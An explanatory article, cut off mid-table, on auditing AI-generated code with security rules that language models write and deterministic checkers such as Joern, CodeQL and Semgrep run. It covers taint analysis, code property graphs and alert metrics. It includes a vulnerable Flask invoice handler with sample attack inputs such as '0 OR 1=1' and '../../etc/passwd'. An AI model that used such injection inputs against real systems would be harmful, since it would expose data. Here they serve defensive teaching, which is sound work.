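# Auditing AI-generated code with security rules written by language models and run by a deterministic graph checker

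## What an audit of AI-generated code has to establish

Security auditors search source code for mistakes that would let an attacker read or alter data, or take control of the machine running the program. They do this partly by reading the code and partly with tools that scan it for known patterns of error. Both methods were developed for code written by people. Today a person with no training can describe an application in plain language and have a language model build all of it. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) warns that such a person may deploy the application without anyone having audited its security decisions. In *SecReason*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave six models 173 programming tasks, and between 13% and 61% of the working programs failed a security test, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

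One way to audit AI-generated code is to split the work into three roles. The code writer, a language model, produces the program. The rule writer, a second model or the same model in a separate session, writes rules. Each rule is a readable check for one kind of security flaw, usually a query over a graph of the program. The checker, an ordinary program with no learned components, runs the rules on the code and issues an alert for each place a rule matches. The checkers that appear most often in research are Joern, CodeQL and Semgrep. GitHub, which maintains CodeQL, already runs it automatically on code from its own coding agent, but with rules written by people.

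When the code changes, only the checker has to run again, and it uses no model. The same version of the checker produces the same alerts for the same code and rules.

### What a rule describes

*Finding Vulnerabilities via LLM-Augmented Semantics-Aware Type-Checking* (Wang, Xu and Asokan, 2026) gives a small Python example of a vulnerability called path traversal. A web application takes a file name from the user's request, joins it to the path of a folder, opens the file and sends back the contents. A user who sends `../../etc/passwd` receives a system file from outside the folder. The request is the source, the point where untrusted data enters, and the call that opens the file is the sink, the point where the data can do harm. Between the two there should be a sanitizer, a step that makes the data safe, such as a test that the final path is still inside the folder. A rule for path traversal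 describes data that flows from a source to a sink without passing through a sanitizer. The search for such flows is called taint analysis.

The result then depends on which functions the rule treats as sources, sinks and sanitizers. Wang and colleagues give the example of `to_markdown`, a function that reads the file at whatever path it receives, from a library with millions of installations a month. Neither CodeQL nor Bandit, a checker for Python, treated it as a sink, so both missed flaws that ran through it. They also describe a repair that added a call to a function named `allowed_file`. A programmer could guess its purpose from the name, but CodeQL did not treat it as a sanitizer.

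The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) assigns a number to each kind of weakness, such as CWE-22 for path traversal and CWE-89 for SQL injection. A Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) number identifies one publicly recorded flaw in one product. For example, CVE-2025-55149 is a path traversal through `to_markdown` in a web application. Rules are designed to detect a CWE, but tests of those rules usually count CVEs.

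All of this is static analysis, which examines code without running it, whereas dynamic analysis runs the program and watches what happens. A crash on a real input is stronger evidence than a suspicious path on a graph, but the test has to reach the flaw, and something has to detect the harm. A memory error often crashes the program, but Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) observe in *The History Is the Detector* that a successful command injection may look like normal operation. Static analysis covers code that no test has reached, and it doesn't need a working installation. But no algorithm can answer the relevant questions correctly for every possible program, so static analysis has to approximate, and any rule broad enough to be useful will sometimes miss a flaw or raise a false alarm.

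### The alternatives and what they cost

The traditional alternative is for security experts to write the rules, which is slow. *Neuro-symbolic Static Analysis with LLM-generated Vulnerability Patterns* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports that one Joern rule for prototype pollution, a JavaScript flaw in which an attacker tampers with an object from which other objects inherit, took about three weeks to draft and another month to refine. The paper's own system used a language model to write rules for 12 kinds of flaw in 61.5 hours, at an average of $36 in model charges per kind. The $36 excludes the work of collecting the 212 known vulnerabilities that the system needed to learn from. Scanning all the test projects then took 21.6 hours of processor time and no further calls to a model. On 343 other known vulnerabilities, the model-written rules found 269 and raised 197 false alarms, while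 the experts' rules found 222 and raised 184.

The other alternative is to have a model read the code and give the verdict itself, without rules, so that it can notice flaws no one has written a rule for. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, this method found 185 of the 343 and raised 182 false alarms. It would probably do better today, because the model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 system, and it read one file at a time, whereas a current agent can follow a call through a whole project.

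Results still vary between runs when a model judges the code. Wu and colleagues built a scanner in which fixed rules and filters pick out suspicious places and a model then judges each one. They ran it ten times on the same copy of Pillow, a Python imaging library. The fixed stage picked out the same 8,115 places every time, but the model reported between 125 and 147 flawed locations per run. It reported 243 different locations in all, and only 56 of them in every run. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) likewise reports that no model it tested gave consistent results over three identical runs. In Wu and colleagues' tests, each run cost about $161 with a small model, and a single run with a stronger one cost about $900. A checker that runs finished rules avoids this cost.

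A repeatable result can still be wrong. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) scanned ten small JavaScript applications five times each with five configurations of Claude and with Snyk Code, a conventional scanner. They work for Snyk and used Snyk Code's own findings as the reference, so its score of 100% means only that it agreed with itself, as they acknowledge. Two cases are more informative than the scores. In one application, a function builds an SQL query from user input but only prints it, and the models wrongly reported SQL injection in all 25 runs. In another, the models again reported SQL injection in all 25 runs, but Snyk Code never did. Tal, Kloos and colleagues think the models were probably right, in which case Snyk Code missed the vulnerability every time.

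The stronger argument for rules is that people can inspect them. A reviewer can read a rule, try it on examples, correct it and keep it for the next project, and a third party can rerun the audit and get the same alerts. A model's verdict may come with a good explanation, but that explanation applies only to one place in the code and a single run.

The audit is still subject to the randomness of language models, but only when the rules are written. The same model can produce different rules in two sessions, and a bad rule will then cause the same errors every time it is run. Wang and colleagues reject model-written rules partly because models hallucinate, so somebody has to verify each rule before use, which reduces the labour saved. They also doubt that rigid rules can capture every kind of flaw. In their own design, an algorithm walks through the program while a model judges each step.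 This secures coverage but brings the model's cost and variability back into every scan.

### Counting right and wrong alerts

Suppose an audit covers 200 programs, 40 of which contain a flaw. An alert on a flawed program is a true positive, and an alert on a program without a flaw is a false positive. A flawed program with no alert is a false negative, and a program with neither a flaw nor an alert is a true negative. The table gives invented counts for a narrow set of rules and a broad one.

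| | Narrow rules | Broad rules |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP) | 4 | 36 |
| False positives (FP) | 1 | 84 |
| False negatives (FN) | 36 | 4 |
| True negatives (TN) | 159 | 76 |
| Recall = TP / (TP + FN) | 4 / 40 = 10% | 36 / 40 = 90% |
| Precision = TP / (TP + FP) | 4 / 5 = 80% | 36 / 120 = 30% |
| False discovery rate = FP / (TP + FP) | 1 / 5 = 20% | 84 / 120 = 70% |
| F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.16 / 0.90 = 0.18 | 0.54 / 1.20 = 0.45 |

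Recall is the share of real flaws that the checker reports. Precision is the share of alerts that are real, and the false discovery rate is one minus precision. F1 combines precision and recall but stays near the lower of the two, so the narrow rules get 0.18 despite a precision of 80%. Because F1 weights both equally, an auditor who worries far more about missed flaws than about time wasted on false alerts should look at precision and recall separately.

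Precision also has to be compared with a baseline. One program in five is flawed here, so an auditor who picked programs at random would be right 20% of the time, and the broad rules' 30% is only a modest improvement. The same baseline applies to programs that pass the audit. The narrow rules raise no alert on 195 programs, and 36 of those (18%) are flawed, so a program that passes is only slightly less likely to be flawed than one picked at random. Of the 80 programs that pass the broad rules, only 5% are flawed.

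Real checkers show the same split. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran Semgrep and Bandit on working programs from three models. On one set of tasks, precision was 75% to 83% and recall was 4% to 6%. On another set, whose designers had kept only tasks that tend to set off these checkers, precision was 48% to 61% and recall was 80% to 94%. The checkers were the same, so recall depends on the test set as much as on the tool. These percentages are not comparable with those of Li and colleagues, who count individual known flaws. Lunghi and colleagues count whole programs, so an alert about a harmless line still counts as a hit if the program has a real flaw elsewhere.

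### Three readings of a clean result

When a checker finishes without an alert, we can be certain only that no rule matched, which would also be true if the list of rules were empty. Anyone can confirm the result by running the checker again.

A customer is more likely to hear that the code has no flaw of the kinds the rules cover. That claim depends on recall, measured on code similar to that being audited, and is always a matter of degree. Wang and colleagues claim only that a program that passes is free of the vulnerabilities "detectable by" their system, which is a smaller set than all path traversals or all SQL injections.

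The strongest claim an audit could make is that the code is secure, which means it is also free of flaws that no rule covers. An online shop, for example, might handle its database queries flawlessly but let any logged-in customer open any other customer's invoice. The shop fails to check who may see which invoice, even though no sanitizer is missing. According to Lunghi and colleagues, pattern-based rules cannot detect missing authorization checks or business logic errors at all.

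In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) reviewed 1,080 model-written samples and judged 61% of them secure. Semgrep passed a similar share, 60%, but its reports matched the human judgement only 65% of the time. CodeQL passed 80% and matched 61% of the time. If those percentages refer to one verdict per sample, about 43 of every 60 samples that Semgrep passed were secure, so a pass raised the chance that a sample was secure from 61% to about 72%. A pass from CodeQL raised it only to about 64%, or 51 of every 80.

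### Evidence in two halves

Most of the research tests only part of the arrangement. Some studies, such as that of Li and colleagues, have models write rules and test them on human-written code. *CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also does this. It gave agents 300 tasks, each built on a publicly recorded flaw and its fix, and asked for a rule that would catch the flaw. On average, 74% of attempts produced a rule that distinguished the flawed version from the fixed one, but only 32% passed all the tests, which also covered false alarms and whether the rule captured the actual cause. The best combination of model and software reached 45%. Other studies, such as that of Firouzi and Ghafari, run human-written rules on model-written code.

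Neither half alone shows whether model-written rules can audit model-written code. Success on human-written code shows that a model can write a working rule, but model-written code has its own types of flaws, which a rule based on an old mistake in a mature project may never match. Tests of human-written rules on model-written code show what the checker can do with such code, but not whether a model could have written the rules. The percentages from the two halves can't be multiplied together, because they describe different flaws in different programs. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) sees "every reason to expect" that models' ability to find flaws in human-written code will carry over to generated code, which may well be true but is still only an expectation.

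Han and colleagues tested agent-written Semgrep rules on AI-generated code. Six models had produced 888 working programs, 324 of them insecure. Semgrep's official rules caught 36.7% of the insecure programs. An agent then studied the output of two of the models and wrote new rules, which caught 99.7% with a precision of 98.2%. The new rules did almost as well on programs from the four models whose output the agent had not seen. In a separate held-out test, the agent wrote rules from a random half of the tasks. These rules caught 97.0% of the insecure programs in that half, but only 7.0% in the other half, which had played no part in writing the rules.

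The 7.0% does not show that model-written rules must fail on model-written code. Han and colleagues fitted their rules to their own tasks because they wanted near-complete coverage of those tasks to test a repair method. Li and colleagues had their system remove details specific to one example, such as exact variable names, and their rules kept a recall of 78% on unseen human-written projects. The two experiments differ both in how the rules were written and in who wrote the code, so the gap between 78% and 7% cannot be attributed to either difference. Separating the two effects would require testing rules written by the more general method on model-written programs for tasks the rule writer had never seen.

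## Turning source code into a graph and running a rule on it

The simplest way to look for a flaw in a program is to search its text, which sometimes works. *Modeling and Discovering Vulnerabilities with Code Property Graphs* (Yamaguchi, Golde and colleagues, 2014) describes how the security researcher Esser used a single text pattern to find a buffer overflow in libssh2, a library for secure remote connections. The pattern matched arithmetic inside a call that reserves memory. libssh2 reserved `namelen + 1` bytes. If an attacker set `namelen` to the largest 32-bit number, the sum wrapped round to zero and the program copied a long message into a tiny buffer. But the pattern would also have matched if no attacker could influence `namelen`, or if an earlier line had limited its size. To tell those cases apart, a checker has to track where a value comes from and what happens to it before it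 is used.

Yamaguchi and colleagues put that information into a single structure, the code property graph, and built the first version of Joern around it. The handler below, from an online shop, illustrates how the graph is constructed. It uses Flask, a Python web framework, and MySQLdb, a library for MySQL databases.

```python
 1  @app.get("/invoice")
 2  @login_required
 3  def show_invoice():
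 4      invoice_id = request.args.get("invoice_id")
 5      if invoice_id is None:
 6          return "No invoice given", 400
 7      sql = "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = " + invoice_id
 8      cursor = MySQLdb.connect(db="shop").cursor()
 9      cursor.execute(sql)
10      return jsonify(cursor.fetchone())
```

The handler has two flaws. Line 7 pastes the user's input into an SQL command, which allows SQL injection. If the user sends `0 OR 1=1` instead of a number, the condition holds for every invoice in the table, and an input with a `UNION` clause can read other tables. The handler also never checks that the invoice belongs to the logged-in customer. The rule below targets only the injection.

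### Building the graph

A parser first turns the text into a syntax tree, which records how expressions nest. Operators and calls form the inner nodes, and names and constants form the leaves. Line 7 becomes:

```
assignment
├── sql
└── +
    ├── "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = "
    └── invoice_id
```

With the tree alone, a rule can find every call to `execute` whose argument is not a constant. This rule would flag a lot of harmless code, because the tree does not show that line 7 runs before line 9, or that `sql` on line 9 holds the value computed on line 7.

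The control-flow graph adds the order of execution. Its nodes are statements and conditions, and an edge from one to another means the second can run directly after the first. In the handler, line 4 leads to line 5. From line 5, an edge labelled "true" leads to line 6, where the function ends, and an edge labelled "false" leads through lines 7 to 10.

Data dependences connect the place where a variable gets its value to the places that use that value. The checker derives them from the control-flow graph with a standard compiler calculation called reaching definitions. For each statement n it computes which assignments may still be in force before n runs, IN(n), and after it, OUT(n):

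```
IN(n)  = union of OUT(p) over all statements p that can run directly before n
OUT(n) = GEN(n) ∪ (IN(n) − KILL(n))
```

GEN(n) is the assignment that n makes, if any, and KILL(n) is every other assignment to the same variable. The checker repeats the calculation until the sets stop changing. It then draws an edge from each assignment to every statement that uses the variable while the assignment is in force. The edges for `invoice_id` run from line 4 to lines 5 and 7, and the edge for `sql` runs from line 7 to line 9. Inserting `sql = "SELECT 1"` after line 8 would kill the assignment on line 7 and remove the edge from line 7 to line 9.

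Control dependences record which conditions decide whether a statement runs. Line 6 runs only if the condition on line 5 is true, and lines 7 to 10 run only if it is false, so all five depend on line 5.

Every statement and condition has a node in each of these graphs, and only the syntax tree has any further nodes. The graphs can therefore share one set of nodes, V, and the combined graph simply has all their edges, E. Formally, Yamaguchi and colleagues define a property graph as G = (V, E, λ, μ), where λ gives each edge a label and μ attaches properties, such as a line of code or a variable name, to nodes and edges. Two nodes may have several edges between them, with different labels. Yamaguchi, Lottmann and colleagues, in *Code Property Graph Specification 1.1*, set out the labels that Joern uses today. Simplified to whole lines, some of the handler's edges are:

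| Label | From | To | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AST | assignment on line 7 | the `+` inside it | the sum is part of the assignment |
| CFG | line 7 | line 8 | line 8 can run directly after line 7 |
| CDG | condition on line 5 | line 7 | the condition decides whether line 7 runs |
| REACHING_DEF, with the property VARIABLE = `sql` | line 7 | line 9 | line 9 uses the value assigned on line 7 |

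Programs rarely have all their code in one function. Suppose lines 7 to 9 were in a separate function, `load_invoice(number)`, which the handler called with `invoice_id`. Joern would add a CALL edge from the call to the function and match the argument `invoice_id` to the parameter `number`, so that a search could continue inside `load_invoice`. The 2014 version linked functions this way, but its searches stayed within one function. According to a later article by Joern's developers, the current version computes the flows within each function in advance and joins them across functions and files when a query runs.

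Python source code doesn't always show which function a call will reach, because that can depend on an object that exists only at run time. Joern then links the call to an empty placeholder, as it does for functions in outside libraries whose code it doesn't have, such as MySQLdb's `execute`. The library's code is often on the same disk, but according to Joern's *Python* page, Joern by default ignores the project's virtual environment, the folder where Python usually installs a project's libraries.

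### Results on the Linux kernel

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested the idea on a version of the Linux kernel with about 1.3 million lines of code. The graph had 52 million nodes and 87 million edges, and building it took 110 minutes on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. They wrote four rules by hand, which together ran in under 40 seconds and led them to 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities. Kernel developers had fixed 17 of these by publication and were working on the last.

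Their rule for buffer overflows traced data from places where the kernel receives it from ordinary programs (the sources) to arguments that set how many bytes to copy (the sinks). The rule treated a length as safe if the code compared it with anything or reserved a buffer of exactly that length. It returned 11 functions, 7 of which contained a real overflow, a precision of 64%. Its recall is unknown because nobody knows how many such overflows the kernel contained. The rule may have missed some because it accepted any comparison, even an incorrect one. Yamaguchi and colleagues present this as a deliberate choice to miss some flaws in exchange for fewer false alarms.

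They also sorted the 88 kernel vulnerabilities made public in 2012 into 12 types and asked which types a rule could describe. Rules that used only the syntax tree could describe one type, while rules that used the full graph could describe 10, at least in part. Those 10 types cover 72 of the 88 vulnerabilities. The other two types were race conditions, which depend on timing, and design errors, which depend on what the program was meant to do. They judged whether rules could describe each type but did not run rules against the individual vulnerabilities, so the figure of 72 does not measure recall.

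### Writing the rule

A taint rule names three sets of nodes: sources S, sinks T and sanitizers Z. Let D be the set of data-flow edges. The checker raises an alert for a source s and a sink t if there is a sequence of nodes v₀, v₁, …, vₙ such that

- v₀ = s and vₙ = t,
- each pair (vᵢ₋₁, vᵢ) is an edge in D, and
- no vᵢ belongs to Z.

This works well when the sanitizer changes the value. If line 7 used `str(int(invoice_id))`, the data would have to pass through `int`, which rejects anything that isn't a whole number. But programmers often test a value and leave it unchanged, for example with `if not invoice_id.isdigit(): return`. The data-flow edge from line 4 to line 7 bypasses the test, so the rule would still raise an alert.

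Yamaguchi and colleagues add a condition to deal with this. For every data-flow edge on the path, there must also be a route through the control-flow graph on which no statement reassigns the variable or matches the description of a sanitizer. With an `isdigit` test before line 7, every route from line 4 to line 7 goes through the test, and the alert disappears. It would also disappear if the program logged a warning when the test failed and then continued to line 7, because the definition requires only that the test be there.

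Joern's *Data-Flow Steps* documents the query step that searches for these paths, `reachableByFlows`. A rule for the handler takes three lines:

```scala
def source = cpg.call.code("request\\.args")
def sink   = cpg.call.name("execute").argument(1)
sink.reachableByFlows(source).p
```

`cpg` is the code property graph. The first line selects every place where the program reads `request.args`, which Joern represents as a call to a built-in operator. The second selects the first argument of every call to a function named `execute`, and the third prints the paths between them. The rule lists no sanitizers, but a rule writer can add one by declaring how data moves through a function. Joern's *Custom Data-Flow Semantics* gives the example of a cleaning function whose return value is safe while the variable passed to it stays tainted. A program that cleans the value and then uses the original variable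 would still trigger an alert.

Matching on the name `execute` is crude. It would also match an `execute` method that has nothing to do with databases, and it would miss `executemany`, which runs the same SQL command for a list of values. CodeQL can follow an object from the import of its library to its use. GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 3* (2024) builds up a query for a Flask handler almost identical to this one. Without its imports and header, a CodeQL version of the invoice rule looks like this:

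```ql
module InvoiceConfig implements DataFlow::ConfigSig {
  predicate isSource(DataFlow::Node n) { n instanceof RemoteFlowSource }
  predicate isSink(DataFlow::Node n) { n = any(SqlExecution e).getSql() }
}

module InvoiceFlow = TaintTracking::Global<InvoiceConfig>;

from InvoiceFlow::PathNode a, InvoiceFlow::PathNode b
where InvoiceFlow::flowPath(a, b)
select b.getNode(), a, b, "SQL text contains data from a web request"
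```

`RemoteFlowSource` and `SqlExecution` are lists that GitHub maintains. The first includes Flask's `request`, and the second includes `execute` in MySQLdb and in other libraries that follow Python's common database interface. `getSql` selects the argument that holds the SQL text. An optional predicate, `isBarrier`, can specify the sanitizers. The rule uses `TaintTracking` because plain data-flow analysis follows a value only while it stays the same, and would lose track of `invoice_id` at the `+` on line 7. Taint tracking continues into the combined string.

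### Running the rule on two versions

The usual repair for SQL injection is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the value separately. Two lines of the handler change:

```python
 7      sql = "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = %s"
 9      cursor.execute(sql, (invoice_id,))
```

The database library now inserts the value itself, with whatever quoting it needs, so the user can no longer change the command. Following the data-flow edges backwards from the sink gives a different result for each version:

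| Step | Original handler | Parameterised query |
|---|---|---|
| Find the sink | `sql`, first argument on line 9 | `sql`, first argument on line 9 |
| Find where its value was assigned | line 7, a constant plus `invoice_id` | line 7, a constant |
| Follow what went into that value | `invoice_id`, assigned on line 4 | nothing left to follow |
| Reach a source? | yes, `request.args` on line 4 | no |
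| Result | alert, with the path from line 4 through line 7 to line 9 | no alert |

User data still reaches `execute` in the repaired version, but as the second argument, which is not a sink. A rule that treated every argument as a sink would raise an alert on the correct repair. The check for `None` on line 5 affects neither result, because the rule does not list it as a sanitizer.

In Joern, getting a clean result on the repaired version takes one more step. `execute` is an outside function, and Joern assumes by default that any argument of an outside function could taint any other. It could therefore treat the SQL text as tainted by the user's value, and the rule could raise a false alarm. The rule writer can prevent this by declaring that each argument of `execute` affects only itself, written `1->1 2->2` in Joern. The same kind of declaration would be wrong for `request.args.get` on line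 4, where the path exists only because Joern lets taint pass through a function whose code it does not have.

The rule also misses an unsafe case shown in *SQL query built from user-controlled sources*, GitHub's documentation for CodeQL's standard SQL injection query. In that case, the programmer passes the value separately but puts quotation marks around the placeholder, as in `'%s'`. The library adds its own quotation marks, which cancel out the programmer's, so the value can again change the command. The checker would find no user data flowing into the SQL text, so neither version of the invoice rule would raise an alert.

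### Graph, database or patterns

CodeQL stores the program in a relational database, but the content is much the same. GitHub's *About CodeQL* lists a syntax tree, a control-flow graph and a data-flow graph among the things the database represents. An edge in a graph can be a row in a table with two columns, "from" and "to". The larger difference is in the query language. According to GitHub's *QL language specification*, CodeQL's language QL is a dialect of Datalog, a logic language in which rules can refer to themselves. Stripped down to that logic, the taint rule is:

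```
reached(x) if source(x)
reached(y) if reached(x) and flow(x, y) and not sanitizer(y)
alert(y)   if reached(y) and sink(y)
```

The second line refers to itself, so it covers paths of any length. QL's semantics are "stratified", meaning the engine works out the complete set of sanitizers before it applies the "not", so the result doesn't depend on the order the engine tries the rules in.

Semgrep rules look more like the code they search. The invoice rule is a short file:

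```yaml
rules:
  - id: invoice-sql-injection
    mode: taint
    languages: [python]
    severity: ERROR
    message: SQL text contains data from a web request
    pattern-sources:
      - pattern: request.args.get(...)
    pattern-sinks:
      - patterns:
          - pattern: $CURSOR.execute($SQL, ...)
          - focus-metavariable: $SQL
```

The three dots stand for any arguments, and the last line restricts the sink to the SQL text. A Python programmer could read this without learning a query language. According to Semgrep's documentation, the free version follows data only within one function. If the database code moved into `load_invoice`, the free version would no longer find the path, but the paid version can. The paid version can also follow data across files for some languages, if the user turns that option on and the rule allows it.

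| | Joern | CodeQL | Semgrep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules are written as | queries over a graph, in a language based on Scala | logical queries over a database, in QL | patterns that resemble code, in a YAML file |
| Suited to | rules that mix syntax, control flow and data flow freely | rules that build on GitHub's lists of sources and sinks | short rules about recognisable code |
| Data flow across functions | yes | yes | paid version only |
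| What it needs from the code | source text, even if incomplete | source text, and for compiled languages often a build it can observe | source text |
| Published cost | 110 minutes to import 1.3 million lines (2014 version, on a laptop) | 8 GB of memory for under 100,000 lines, 64 GB for over a million | at least 4 GB per processor core for flows across files |

All three need a separate front end, the component that reads the source code, for each language they support, and the quality varies. Joern's developers rate their own as very mature for C, C++ and Java, mature for Python and JavaScript, and less mature for Ruby and C#. A correct rule can still fail if the front end misreads the program. Joern accepts code that does not build or has parts missing, which could be useful for generated code, since an auditor may receive it before anyone has got it to run. For compiled languages, CodeQL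 typically monitors a normal build and records what the compiler processes. For interpreted languages such as Python, it works directly on the source.

The figures in the table come from different years and were measured in different ways, so they do not show which checker uses the fewest resources. GitHub's *Recommended hardware resources for running CodeQL* gives starting points for buying a machine, and the Joern figure is for a prototype that used a general-purpose database, which its developers have since replaced with their own. The figures do show that all of these checkers can run on ordinary hardware. Scans are also getting faster. Semgrep (2026) advertised "up to 75%" faster scans after redesigning how its paid engine follows data between files. Its 95th-percentile scan time fell by a quarter, from 10 minutes to 7 minutes 30 seconds.

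### What repeatability guarantees

A checker's alerts are repeatable because the parser, the reaching-definitions calculation and the path search all follow fixed procedures. But if a checker abandons a search after a set number of seconds, it may produce fewer alerts on a slow machine than on a fast one.

To let others reproduce a result, an auditor has to record the rules, the checker's version and libraries, the settings and the exact state of the code. CodeQL's results change when GitHub adds a library to its list of sources, and Joern's may change when someone includes the virtual environment in the graph. In its documentation, Semgrep advises rule writers to state certain settings even when they match the defaults, so that a later change to the defaults doesn't break the rule. In 2023 GitHub introduced a new way of writing taint queries and announced that it would retire the old one,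 which many published examples still use.

A repeatable result can still be wrong, but the error is easier to correct. If someone adds the missing `executemany` to the rule for the handler and reruns the checker, any new alerts must come from that change.

### Why every checker approximates

No checker can be right about every program. Suppose we insert a call to some function `f()`, which contains no security flaw, just before line 9 of the original handler. The injection is then possible only if `f()` finishes, because otherwise the program never reaches the database. A checker that was always right about the injection could therefore be used to determine whether any such `f` finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for all programs. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial question about what programs do, and Yamaguchi and colleagues cite this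 limit as the reason their method can only point to potentially vulnerable code.

The theorem concerns all possible programs, so it does not rule out a checker that gives the right answer on every program a particular company has written. It also does not predict how often a checker will be wrong in practice. When a rule misses the flaw in a ten-line handler, the cause is almost certainly the rule or the front end, and someone can fix it.

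The theorem does force a choice about uncertain cases. An over-approximating checker reports every flow it cannot rule out, so it catches every flow that can really happen but can also raise false alarms. An under-approximating checker reports only the flows it can show are possible, so its alerts are all real but it misses some flaws.

Joern over-approximates at calls to outside functions. Its documentation gives the example of `x = foo.bar(a, b)`, where `a` holds malicious data and only `x` receives it. Without a description of `bar`, Joern marks `a`, `x`, `b` and `foo` as tainted. If the program then sends all four to a sink, the alerts for `b` and `foo` are false. The free version of Semgrep under-approximates when it stops at the end of a function. A rule also under-approximates if its list of sinks is too short.

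Most checkers do both in different parts of the same search, so in general neither guarantee holds for the whole result. A rule writer can shift the balance between false alarms and missed vulnerabilities but cannot eliminate both. Suppose the shop had a function `clean_id` meant to strip everything but digits. Declaring it as a sanitizer would remove a false alarm wherever the shop used it. But if `clean_id` returned its input unchanged whenever an error occurred, the same declaration would hide a real injection.

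## Choosing how much of the rule the model writes

Writing the invoice rule requires knowing that `request.args` holds untrusted data and that `execute` runs SQL, which anyone who has used Flask and MySQLdb could say. It also requires turning those facts into a working query, in a language that few people write. A model trained on a lot of Python may do well at the first part and badly at the second, so an auditor doesn't have to delegate the whole rule. The table lists five ways to divide the work, starting with the least delegation.

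| Option | What the model would write for the invoice rule | What people supply beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | `request.args` is a source, and the first argument of `execute` is a sink | a finished query with gaps for the labels |
| Fixed form | a short form that asks for data flows between two named places | a program that turns forms into queries |
| Ready-made tools | a series of requests, such as "list the calls to `execute`" | the tools |
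| Whole query | the complete Joern, CodeQL or Semgrep rule | the checker and its libraries |
| Program | code that inspects the handler step by step | an analysis engine that the code plugs into |

### Labels for an expert's query

Li, Dutta and Naik (2024), in *IRIS*, describe a system of the same name that leaves the query to experts. It takes a Java project and one kind of flaw, and works in four stages:

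1. CodeQL lists the outside functions that the project calls and the parameters of the project's own public functions. The parameters matter because the test projects are libraries, whose users may pass in untrusted data.
2. A model labels the items on this list as sources, sinks or neither. It receives them in batches, in some cases with the project's documentation.
3. CodeQL runs a query that the researchers wrote for that kind of flaw, using the model's labels instead of CodeQL's own lists.
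4. The model reads the code around each reported path and discards the paths it considers false alarms.

IRIS found a flaw that CodeQL missed in cron-utils, a library for handling job schedules. A public function, `isValid`, takes text from the user, and that text can end up in an error message that the program passes to `buildConstraintViolationWithTemplate`. That outside function evaluates any expression in the message, so an attacker can run commands on the server. CodeQL could follow the data but lacked the labels. Once the model supplied them, CodeQL reported eight paths, and the model discarded five as false alarms.

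Such labels form a list of functions, and a reviewer can check each entry without knowing CodeQL's language. The errors are also easy to understand, since a wrong label adds false alarms and a missing one makes the checker miss flaws. But the list can have hundreds of entries. The fourth stage is harder to review, and it requires a model to run during every scan. An auditor who wants repeatable alerts could save the labels and stop after the third stage, but would get more false alarms.

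In the original test, IRIS with GPT-4 found 55 of 120 known flaws, while CodeQL with its own lists of sources and sinks found 27. IRIS found fewer flaws when the model supplied only one of the lists. It found 36 with the model's sources and CodeQL's sinks, and 24 with CodeQL's sources and the model's sinks, which was fewer than CodeQL found alone.

GPT-4 is now an old model, but later tests of IRIS help show which part of the result still holds. In a re-test on 132 Java flaws, IRIS's labels raised CodeQL's detections from 37 to 68 and its false alarms from 254 to 324. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran IRIS and CodeQL on 130 CVEs in *QLCoder*, as a comparison for their own system, which writes whole queries. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used 105 Java flaws of the four kinds that IRIS originally covered in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*.

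| Test | CodeQL found | IRIS found | CodeQL's precision | IRIS's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 120 flaws | 27 (22.5%) | 55 (45.8%) | 10.0% | 15.2% |
| Re-test, 132 flaws | 37 (28.0%) | 68 (51.5%) | 12.7% | 17.3% |
| Re-test, 130 CVEs | 26 (20.0%) | 46 (35.4%) | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| Re-test, 105 flaws, IRIS with GPT-4 | 17 (16.2%) | 43 (41.0%) | 8.1% | 5.4% |

The precision figures are comparable only within a row, because some are averages over projects and others pool all the alerts. Recall rose in every test, while precision rose in two and fell in two. The tests on 130 and 105 flaws draw largely on a benchmark by Li, Dutta and Naik, who also helped develop QLCoder. So these two tests are better evidence of whether the gain in recall is reproducible than of whether it carries over to other projects.

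More labels can also overload the checker. In the test on 130 CVEs, nine of IRIS's queries had so many sources and sinks that CodeQL ran out of memory, and Wang, Li and colleagues counted them as misses.

Li, Dutta and Naik did not ask the model to label sanitizers because they expected sanitizers to vary little for their four kinds of flaw. The `allowed_file` repair described earlier is a counterexample for one of the four, path traversal. In that repair, a programmer wrote a new sanitizer for one application, so no general list would contain it.

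Even with perfect labels, a checker can miss many flaws. Li, Jiang and colleagues gave CodeQL a complete list of the functions that allocate and free memory in several C projects, and its recall on 50 memory leaks rose from 6% to 56%. Most of the remaining misses came from the queries, which often lost track of memory once the program had stored its address in a larger structure. *ARQ* (2026), which has a model refine existing CodeQL queries for C and C++, likewise notes that ordinary taint labels do not directly capture how long memory stays valid or whether two pointers refer to the same memory. An expert has to put such knowledge into the query, so IRIS covers only the kinds of flaw for which someone has written one. It covered four at first, and seven more in the version that the *IRIS* project page dates to July 2025.

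### A fixed form

The model can describe the search it wants without writing the query. Narasimhan (2026), in *Less Is More*, had models fill in a form with a fixed set of fields, which an ordinary program then turned into a Joern query. For the version of the invoice code that keeps its database call in `load_invoice`, the form might read:

```json
{
  "query_type": "data_flow",
  "source": {"kind": "parameter", "method": "load_invoice"},
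  "sink": {"kind": "call", "name": "execute"},
  "output_columns": ["code", "lineNumber"]
}
```

A reviewer can read the form without knowing Joern, and the same form always produces the same query. But the model can specify only what the form has fields for. The example specifies the call to `execute` but not its argument, so it would raise a false alarm on the parameterised query. If the form had no field for the argument, no model, however capable, could use it to exclude parameterised queries.

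Narasimhan compared the form with two other designs. In one, the model wrote the Joern query directly, with help from the documentation. In the other, it called analysis tools one after another. Four open-weight models attempted 20 tasks three times each, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the output of a reference query.

| Model | Direct query | Fixed form | Tools | Forms that were valid and ran |
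|---|---|---|---|---|
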